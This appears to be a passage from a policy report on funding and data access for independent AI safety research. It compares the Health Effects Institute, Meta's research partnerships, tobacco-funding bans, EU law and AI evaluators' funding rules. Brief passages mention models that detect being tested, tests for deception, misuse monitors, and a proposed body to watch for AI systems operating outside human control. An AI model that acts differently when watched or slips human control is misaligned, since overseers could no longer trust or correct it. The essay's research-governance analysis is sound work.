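HEI had asked the same laboratory to study a similar question. Rats breathed exhaust from a new type of diesel engine for up to 30 months, and in 2015 HEI reported that they had not developed lung cancer. The result favored the manufacturers, but people could take it seriously because government bodies had helped pay for the study and HEI's reviewers had published their criticisms alongside it. EUGT's backers wanted the same kind of evidence but had nobody outside the industry to vouch for it.

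A government partner might not have spotted that the Beetle was rigged, since Volkswagen's software fooled the EPA's own tests for years. The cheating came to light after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid West Virginia University to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Any institute that studies a product supplied by its maker can be fooled this way, and an AI developer could do it far more easily than a car maker.

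### What an AI version would need

Cox proposed HEI as a general model for cooperation between government and the organisations it regulates. An AI version would need at least the conditions that made HEI work, starting with a regulator the companies have reason to fear.

The Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute already combines government and company support. But the institute cannot take a model off the market, and the companies contribute voluntarily. If they stopped, the law would not require them to prove anything. The assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would have no regulator among its funders.

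The European Union is closer to the American position of 1977. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The requirement is weaker than the old American duty to prove that a product is harmless, but it has a similar flaw, because the companies do most of the testing and the regulator has to decide whether to believe them. A jointly funded institute could help the regulator decide. If the Commission accepted the institute's studies as part of a company's evidence, developers would have a practical reason to fund it and remain members.

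The hardest condition to meet may be that government and industry have opposed interests, because a government that hopes to gain from AI could easily agree with the developers that some research is better left undone. Europe has less to lose from such research than the United States, because most frontier developers are not European. But those developers could complain that Europe was using safety research against its competitors, so the institute's board would need members approved by both sides.

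Other parties could strengthen the balance. Insurers, hospitals and banks that depend on AI systems would lose money if a safeguard failed, and generally gain from knowing early. They could pay a share of the funding and help approve the board. Civil society groups could also help approve the board, without paying.

HEI's reanalysis may be the part most worth copying. In the Six Cities dispute, companies wanted to see data that academics were protecting. In AI those roles are usually reversed, but the same solution could work. For example, a developer might report that its monitor catches 98 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, but refuse to release the conversations because they contain users' private messages. The institute could take the records in confidence, check a sample, recalculate the figure, and test whether it holds under a different definition of misuse. Both the company and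 its critics would have to agree in advance to let the institute publish whatever it found.

HEI's ordinary studies would be too slow for much AI research because models change quickly. Speed matters less for questions about methods, such as whether a type of test reliably detects deception. To assess claims about a particular model, an AI institute would need standing teams and a review process that takes weeks, and would have to accept that some reports will be rougher than HEI's.

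A joint AI institute's charter should also cover the companies' decisions, including how they judge whether a model is safe to release. The founders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) could leave company conduct out of its charter because the EPA was supposed to police it. Few AI regulators have the staff or information to police AI companies yet.

The companies' half of the money could come from a levy instead of renewable contributions, so that they could not stop paying. The government's half needs protection too. At HEI, the core government grant fell by half from 2024 to 2025, while the companies paid almost the same amount.

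## Access to models and data

An AI institute funded equally by government and industry could still have to ask a developer for access to the model it wanted to study, whereas the Health Effects Institute (HEI) never needed the car companies' permission to measure city air.

An AI developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the records of its training, and the logs of customers' conversations with it. Suppose a philanthropist gives a university $10 million to find out how often a chatbot's safeguards fail in everyday use. The developer isn't funding the study, but it still controls the logs. Without them, the university can attack the safeguards itself but can't learn how often they fail for real customers.

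Social media researchers ran into this problem first. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, took part in two large projects meant to solve it. Foundations paid for one and the company paid for the other, but researchers in both depended on the company for data.

### Social Science One

The first project began in 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a standoff in which no company will give one researcher both access to its data and freedom to publish. Outside academics can publish freely but can't see the data, while consultants inside the company can see it but usually need permission to publish.

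King and Persily's scheme gave inside access to Facebook and the freedom to publish to separate groups of academics. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever they needed inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish from what they saw. The commission would work out which questions the data could answer and invite proposals. Other academics would then compete for grants and data, and could publish without Facebook's approval. King and Persily founded Social Science One to run the scheme.

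The funding was unusually independent. Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled the money, and neither they nor Facebook helped choose the winners.

Facebook still had a say in the general topic and the appointment of the two co-chairs. The company could also block a project that threatened users' privacy, Facebook's own legal position or its "competitive standing", which is a broad category. It described the research as "entirely prospective", meaning it would look at future elections, although the controversy was largely about 2016. In response to such worries, King and Persily said that no company would share data on looser terms. Their main protection was a duty to tell the public if Facebook broke its side of the agreement.

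By August 2019 Facebook had given 83 scholars with approved projects only part of the promised data, and some could not do their research at all, according to a letter from the foundations quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019). The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver. The council, which handled the grants, promised to pay the scholars in full whatever happened.

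Facebook released another data set that September, but the eight foundations decided against further support and the original project wound down at the end of the year, according to one of them, the Hewlett Foundation (2019). In December the co-chairs and Social Science One's European Advisory Committee issued a public statement complaining of "eternal delays". The co-chairs had acted as the project's design required, but the only penalty it provided was bad publicity.

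The foundations blamed technical and legal complexities, and privacy law was probably a real obstacle. Some scholars had no data to analyse, even though they had secure grants from donors with no stake in Facebook.

The main data set arrived after almost two years and covered web links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that it did not match figures Facebook had just released about its most popular posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had left out American users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. Giglietto had signed the 2019 statement, which asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data. No auditor caught this error, and Giglietto could catch it only because Facebook happened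 to publish comparable figures.

Facebook called the mistake in its data a technical error. The mistake had made the company look worse than it was, which supports this explanation. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10 to 7 per cent. Their main conclusion held, but they needed Facebook's corrected data to confirm it.

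### Meta's 2020 election studies

In the second project, Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. Facebook (2020) also said that the academics had committed to publishing in open-access journals.

King and Persily recommended two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the academic side, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose their colleagues only from people already connected with Social Science One.

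Meta's own researchers handled the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it, but they could not load individual users' data onto their own computers, which they would normally do. They could have accessed the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but then they would no longer have been financially separate from the company.

Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he gave several reasons:

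- Meta could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test.
- Meta staff answered precise questions truthfully, but former employees told Wagner that they were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all.
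- Meta's researchers suggested finishing four experiments first, which they expected to show small effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent, but early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". This is roughly true of what they wrote, but much less true of what they could study, because they could only choose from the options Meta told them about.

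### The emergency measures

The 63 temporary measures that Meta introduced around the election mattered most for one of the four experiments. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the measures began in early November.

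Suppose the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithm's feed contained 59. If the measures had cut untrustworthy posts in the algorithm's feed by 24 per cent, that feed would have contained about 78 without them, so the ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by 22 per cent rather than 41. This estimate is rough because the measures began nearly six weeks into a 13-week study and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

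The experiment's authors replied that readers should not apply their results to algorithms from outside the study period, and that they had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might change the results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they stood by their overall conclusions. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

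The authors were right to be cautious, but readers could not learn from a general warning about other ranking systems that this one had changed halfway through. The academics could have looked into the public announcement, but Meta was the only participant that knew exactly what it had changed and when.

Even the critics depended on Meta for data. Bagchi and colleagues made their discovery with a data set that Facebook had shared through Social Science One, under an agreement with the company. When they wrote in 2024, Facebook had not updated the data set for two years, so nobody could have used it to check a study of the 2024 election.

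A more recent Meta project gives four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platform but doesn't let them request the content the teenagers saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues contrast this with Meta's internal research, which found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems and 3.3 per cent of other teenagers' feeds. The outside laboratories could not have found this difference without access to the content, regardless of their honesty or who funded them.

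### What AI developers let outsiders see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to AI systems:

| Access | What the researcher gets | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read the outputs | Does a known trick get past the safeguards? |
| Grey-box | The same, plus a partial view of the model's internals | How close did the model come to giving a forbidden answer? |
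| White-box | The weights, the architecture and all the internal activity | Does the model detect that someone is testing it? |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data or internal test results | Did the developer leave out an unfavourable test? |

Most outsiders get only black-box access. Government testers in Britain and the United States have had more, as have METR and Apollo Research in pilot projects, but the developers decide how much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three standard levels of access and suggests that the deepest might suit evaluations whose results determine whether a model is released. Developers could still refuse access, but standard levels would make their refusals easier to compare.

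Some developers also give researchers free credits. Thinking Machines Lab does this with Tinker, and OpenAI and Anthropic have run credit programmes. With credits, a researcher can ask a model more questions, but can't see anything that a paying customer couldn't.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compares the terms for ordinary use of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. All six prohibit reverse engineering, with some qualifications, and all but DeepSeek restrict using the outputs to train other models. A researcher who tried to reconstruct a model's hidden instructions might therefore break the terms.

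Researchers who test safeguards have a further problem, because their work looks just like misuse. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, they have to ask it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to close their accounts. The second promise matters more for most studies, since an automated system can close an account in seconds. Both promises protect researchers much less if the company alone decides what counts as good faith.

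### How a company can take access back

A developer can stop giving credits just as a donor can stop giving grants, so a researcher who hopes for more has the same reason to be tactful. But a well-funded researcher can buy credits instead. The same is true of Nvidia's gift of computing power, since other companies sell computing power. If a developer stops letting a team examine a model's internals, however, the team cannot buy that access anywhere else.

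Social media companies have already withdrawn access on a large scale. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X ended its affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. They also write that researchers may avoid publishing work based on independently collected data for fear of losing their official access.

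A developer can end a study without any hostility toward it, for instance by retiring a model that few customers use or by restricting access after a security scare. The researcher loses the work either way, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a stated security concern is real or an excuse.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which also charges large platforms for their own supervision, gives researchers a right to some data. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding,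 so arm's-length money could help them qualify.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as a very large search engine, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The duties apply from January 2027. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study risks to elections, public health, children and other matters listed in the law. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

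It isn't clear how much this covers. The 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations never involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI would probably cite trade secrets in objecting to a request for the model's weights.

Experience with social media suggests that using this right will be slow. The portal for requesting non-public data opened only in October 2025. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of that year, six of which researchers withdrew, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers must specify the data they need but may not know what the company has. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that approved researchers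 could retrieve less public material through platforms' official research tools than ordinary users could see by browsing.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to investigate serious risks or check compliance. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work. This could provide much deeper access than Article 40 does, but the Commission decides when to use the power, and academics have no right to start an investigation.

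### What a funding design would need

A fund for AI safety research would need rights of access that do not depend on the company's consent to each project. The simplest version is a contract that developers sign before anyone proposes a study. It would cover every researcher the fund approves, and include these terms:

- An independent panel decides on access. The developer can object only on listed grounds, such as security or privacy, and within a short deadline.
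- The developer keeps the version under study available until the researchers have published and others have had time to check the work. It also gives them a dated record of any changes to the surrounding filters.
- An auditor compares a sample of the data with the company's original records before the researchers rely on it.
- The developer can't close a researcher's account for approved tests, or refuse her next request because it disliked her last paper.
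- A developer that breaks the agreement pays a fixed sum into the fund for each week of delay.

The last term would give the fund a stronger response to delays than Social Science One's public complaint. At $1 million a week, a delay as long as Facebook's would have cost about $100 million.

Companies may all refuse to sign these terms voluntarily, as King and Persily would probably object. A law would then have to impose the terms, perhaps alongside a levy. But King and Persily were arguing against unrestricted access, and these terms let the developer raise real dangers with the panel.

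The most serious danger is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Researchers could work in a secure room at the company, or send their code for the developer to run. The second method is safer, but the developer would run the analysis, as Meta did in 2020. The auditor would therefore have to check that the developer ran the right code on the right model.

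The agreement would also need a register of models, including those a developer uses only internally, because researchers can't request access to models they don't know exist.

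## Whether industry money should be refused altogether

Researchers who study a developer's models need some cooperation from the developer, but they don't have to take its money. Some scientists think nobody who studies an industry's harms should take that industry's money, no matter how carefully a contract or fund separates the two sides.

The argument for arm's-length funding runs roughly like this:

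1. A company influences research through the six control points.
2. A well-designed fund can close those points.
3. The influence that remains is too small to outweigh the value of the research.
4. Industry money pays for research that would not otherwise exist.
5. Researchers should therefore take industry money through such a fund.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) made the case for much greater separation by comparing large technology companies with the tobacco industry. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argue that funding universities can help companies in both industries look responsible, influence universities, affect which questions scientists ask, and find academics who already agree with them.

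They don't claim that technology companies intend all this. Lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' motives, but no lawsuit had done the same for technology companies at the time of writing. They also admit the comparison is imperfect, since most people think technology has done more good than harm. But Google has itself treated a funder's interests as a reason to doubt research. When a campaign group criticised Google's funding of academics, the company questioned the group's work because Oracle, a Google rival, had paid for it.

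Abdalla and Abdalla do not call for a total ban. They would probably accept company money for technical problems, but want anyone who studies technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies. They also ask whether industry could give only to national funding bodies or departments, which would be a kind of arm's-length funding. AI safety research includes both kinds of work. Building a better monitor for AI agents is a technical problem, but testing whether a developer's existing monitor works also means judging the developer.

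### Lent respectability

A company can benefit from a grant without influencing the research. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a 1990 Mississippi trial over the harm cigarettes cause, in which jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. The list would have been just as useful to the industry if every grant had paid for excellent, impartial work.

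A firewall can't prevent this, because the donor only has to mention the gift. The first four premises could therefore all be true and the conclusion still false. The argument also needs a premise that the money does no serious harm except by changing the research.

The journal *Tobacco Control* stopped considering industry-funded papers in 2013, partly for this reason. Its editor, Malone (2013), argued in *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research* that cigarette companies used their scientists as ambassadors to rebuild their reputations, so journals that published the work were serving the companies' public relations. Malone also expected the papers to be a biased sample, because companies would let scientists submit only research that seemed likely to help the companies. The ban covers all papers by authors who take tobacco industry money, even if the industry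 did not fund that study.

Industry funding can bias research and make the donor company look respectable, and these two problems need different remedies. A fund that keeps the company away from the research should reduce bias, but it may make the company look even more respectable, because a gift to a rigorous institute is more impressive than a gift to a compliant one.

Other scientific bodies have taken similar positions. The American Thoracic Society's journals have refused tobacco-funded research since 1995, and *PLoS Medicine* announced the same policy in 2010. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004) set out a scientific society's opposition after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. Several universities also refuse tobacco industry grants. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse did not rule out applicants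 who also took tobacco money, but it advised great caution about them.

Malone acknowledged that the ban might keep some useful studies of less harmful products out of the journal. It probably excluded few papers at first, because the journal very rarely received industry-funded ones. An AI journal with the same rule would exclude much of the field's research, since AI companies employ many of the best researchers and publish a lot of their work.

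In *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* (2009), Cohen, Zeller and colleagues tried to define acceptable tobacco industry funding. One of them worked at the Health Effects Institute. Most of their criteria concern familiar control points: an independent research agenda, competition for grants, researchers' ownership of their data and freedom to publish, good governance, transparency, and protection against conflicts of interest. Others cover what the company would gain in public relations, how to counteract that gain, and whether the scheme is feasible.

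A fund can limit that gain by forbidding donors to advertise their gifts. Keeping the gifts secret would also hide them from readers, who need to know who paid for the research. A levy largely avoids the problem, because a company gets little credit for paying what the law requires.

The foundation that Philip Morris International launched in 2017 cited its bylaws and pledge agreement as protection against the company's influence. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019) examined both documents in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'* and found loopholes. The three were hardly neutral, given Malone's ban, but anyone can check their reading against the documents. In *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), Cohen and colleagues applied their own criteria to the foundation after its leadership and funding terms had changed.

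### Dependence at one remove

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They want about $50 million for its first two or three years, mostly from philanthropists and none from AI companies. They argue that sending company money through intermediary foundations or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants) would recreate the same dependency "at one remove".

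This describes GambleAware and Drinkaware well, but endowments and levies less well. The argument therefore counts against voluntary donations that depend on companies renewing them, not against all industry money.

A fund can also protect its own grants while leaving a university's other income open to industry pressure. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual support for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. No research grants were involved. An AI company that funds scholarships, buildings or conferences could put similar pressure on a university whose researchers get all their money from an independent fund.

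Bollinger and colleagues would accept free model access, computing power and loaned staff from companies, under agreements that stop the companies from influencing the work. They call these contributions practically necessary, but they recognise that an organisation that relies on a developer's computers is badly placed to assess that developer independently. Their position therefore leaves a large gap, because an organisation could still come to depend on a developer that is barred from giving it money.

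### How much influence remains

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to one.

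Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish the funding of another 16 AI ethics researchers. If none of them had received a company grant or award, the share would be 39 per cent; if all of them had, 71 per cent. The figure was also 58 per cent among AI professors generally, so companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla measured how common company funding was, but did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from the others.

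Nobody seems to have measured how much industry influence gets through a well-designed fund. Industrial selection could leave some bias even if the company and the researchers never spoke.

A small bias matters more for some purposes than for others. Suppose independent money pays for 20 studies of AI safeguards, and ten find a serious fault. Industry money then pays for another 20, but because of a slight bias only eight find one. Engineers now know of 18 faults instead of ten, which is useful. But the share of studies that find a fault has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent, which could mislead a government trying to judge how reliable safeguards are.

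Other researchers with access to the model can usually confirm a demonstrated fault, whoever paid to find it. It is much harder to check an overall judgement that a model is safe enough to release. Refusing company money therefore makes more sense for organisations that make such judgements than for those that look for individual faults.

### Would the research exist anyway?

Refusing industry money leaves research unfunded when nobody else will pay for it. *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after two years* (Etter, 2020) reported that Philip Morris International's foundation had approved $156 million in grants. Several went to researchers in low- and middle-income countries, where money for tobacco control is scarce. Anyone who tells those researchers to refuse should be able to say where else they could get funding.

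AI evaluators have a similar problem. In an appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR said that fundraising partly limited its hiring because it had to compete with AI companies' rapidly rising pay.

But voluntary industry money can also displace better funding, such as a compulsory levy. British gambling research gets far more from the levy than it did from GambleAware, which relied on industry donations. That doesn't prove that the donations delayed the levy, but a government has less reason to legislate while an industry is already paying something.

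NIH faced this choice in 2018, when it was planning a partnership with drug companies on pain and addiction research. Some possible donors made opioids and faced lawsuits over the addiction epidemic. Outside advisers recommended against taking the companies' money, and NIH decided to use public money instead. It could still work with the companies' drugs and data. The decision was easier because Congress had just given NIH an extra $500 million for opioid research. NIH's alcohol institute had no such extra funding when it decided it couldn't afford the moderate drinking trial alone.

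Refusal can also benefit companies, because if everyone refuses a developer's money, taxpayers or philanthropists pay to study the risks its product creates. A levy would avoid this, and many people who oppose donations could accept one. Malone's ban, for instance, applies to money from tobacco companies and industry organisations, but does not mention money that governments raise by taxing cigarettes.

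Funders who replace a company have interests of their own. Bollinger and colleagues warn that philanthropists are not democratically accountable and can lose interest faster than governments change. AI safety donors are also concentrated in the United States and Britain, and may neglect risks that matter more elsewhere. Direct government funding could narrow the work to national security. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want donors from several regions and a cap on the proportion of funding from any one donor. Even a varied group of philanthropists, though, may consist largely of people who own shares in AI companies.

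### What AI evaluators accept

METR, which assesses frontier models and the risks from their developers' use of them, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its earlier rule, which Barnes's post describes, allowed employees to give if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts came to less than half of METR's funding.

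AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits and works on standards for them, allows more. It takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts credits for using their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It also accepts gifts from the developers' current and former employees, except executives. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. The advocacy group Encode similarly refuses money from corporations and frontier companies' executives but accepts it from those companies' ordinary employees.

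AVERI's rule is reasonable if the concern is that a company will use a gift as leverage, because a junior engineer has no authority to threaten anyone on the company's behalf. But junior engineers often own shares in the company, so METR's rule is safer if the concern is that donors want those shares to rise.

Even METR's stricter rule doesn't exclude all money from AI investors. METR has received support linked to Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic, through Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AVERI has a different conflict. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and wants auditors to check compliance with standards the company is writing. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. This limits the insurer's leverage, but the insurer still has an interest in more audits.

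METR also relies on developers' cooperation and on free use of their models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships affected the assessment. METR gave companies the option of a "silent exit" and set itself a fairly high bar for challenging their requests to remove passages. It deserves credit for admitting this, but it still needed the companies' goodwill even though it refused their money.

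Other research groups accept company contracts. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Google among the organisations that have paid it. FAR.AI, another non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that confidentiality agreements can stop it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It won't sign agreements that restrict its comments on public models.

Contracts can go wrong even when the work is technical. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it. Epoch later said it should have been more open. OpenAI's competitors had good reason to ask whether the test was fair, even if the problems were excellent.

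### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers could investigate some of the facts in dispute. They could compare studies funded by a levy with studies on the same questions funded by donations, to see how much influence companies keep when they give voluntarily. They could also test how much a gift improves a company's reputation by showing two groups the same news story about an AI company, with only one version mentioning its support for independent safety research. It would be harder to find out whether governments would pay more if companies paid less.

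But people who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about whether to take the money. One person may accept slightly biased research because ignorance seems worse, while another may think it is wrong to help a harmful company look good, even in exchange for useful knowledge. They may also disagree about whether it is better to depend on a company, a billionaire or a government.

The case for refusing industry money depends heavily on what researchers want to happen to the industry. Malone's journal exists to reduce tobacco use, and she would reconsider the ban if companies stopped selling cigarettes. AI safety researchers have no such common aim. Those who want governments to ban superintelligent AI will see any respectability a developer gains as a serious harm, while those who want the developer to build it more safely may find that acceptable in exchange for the research.
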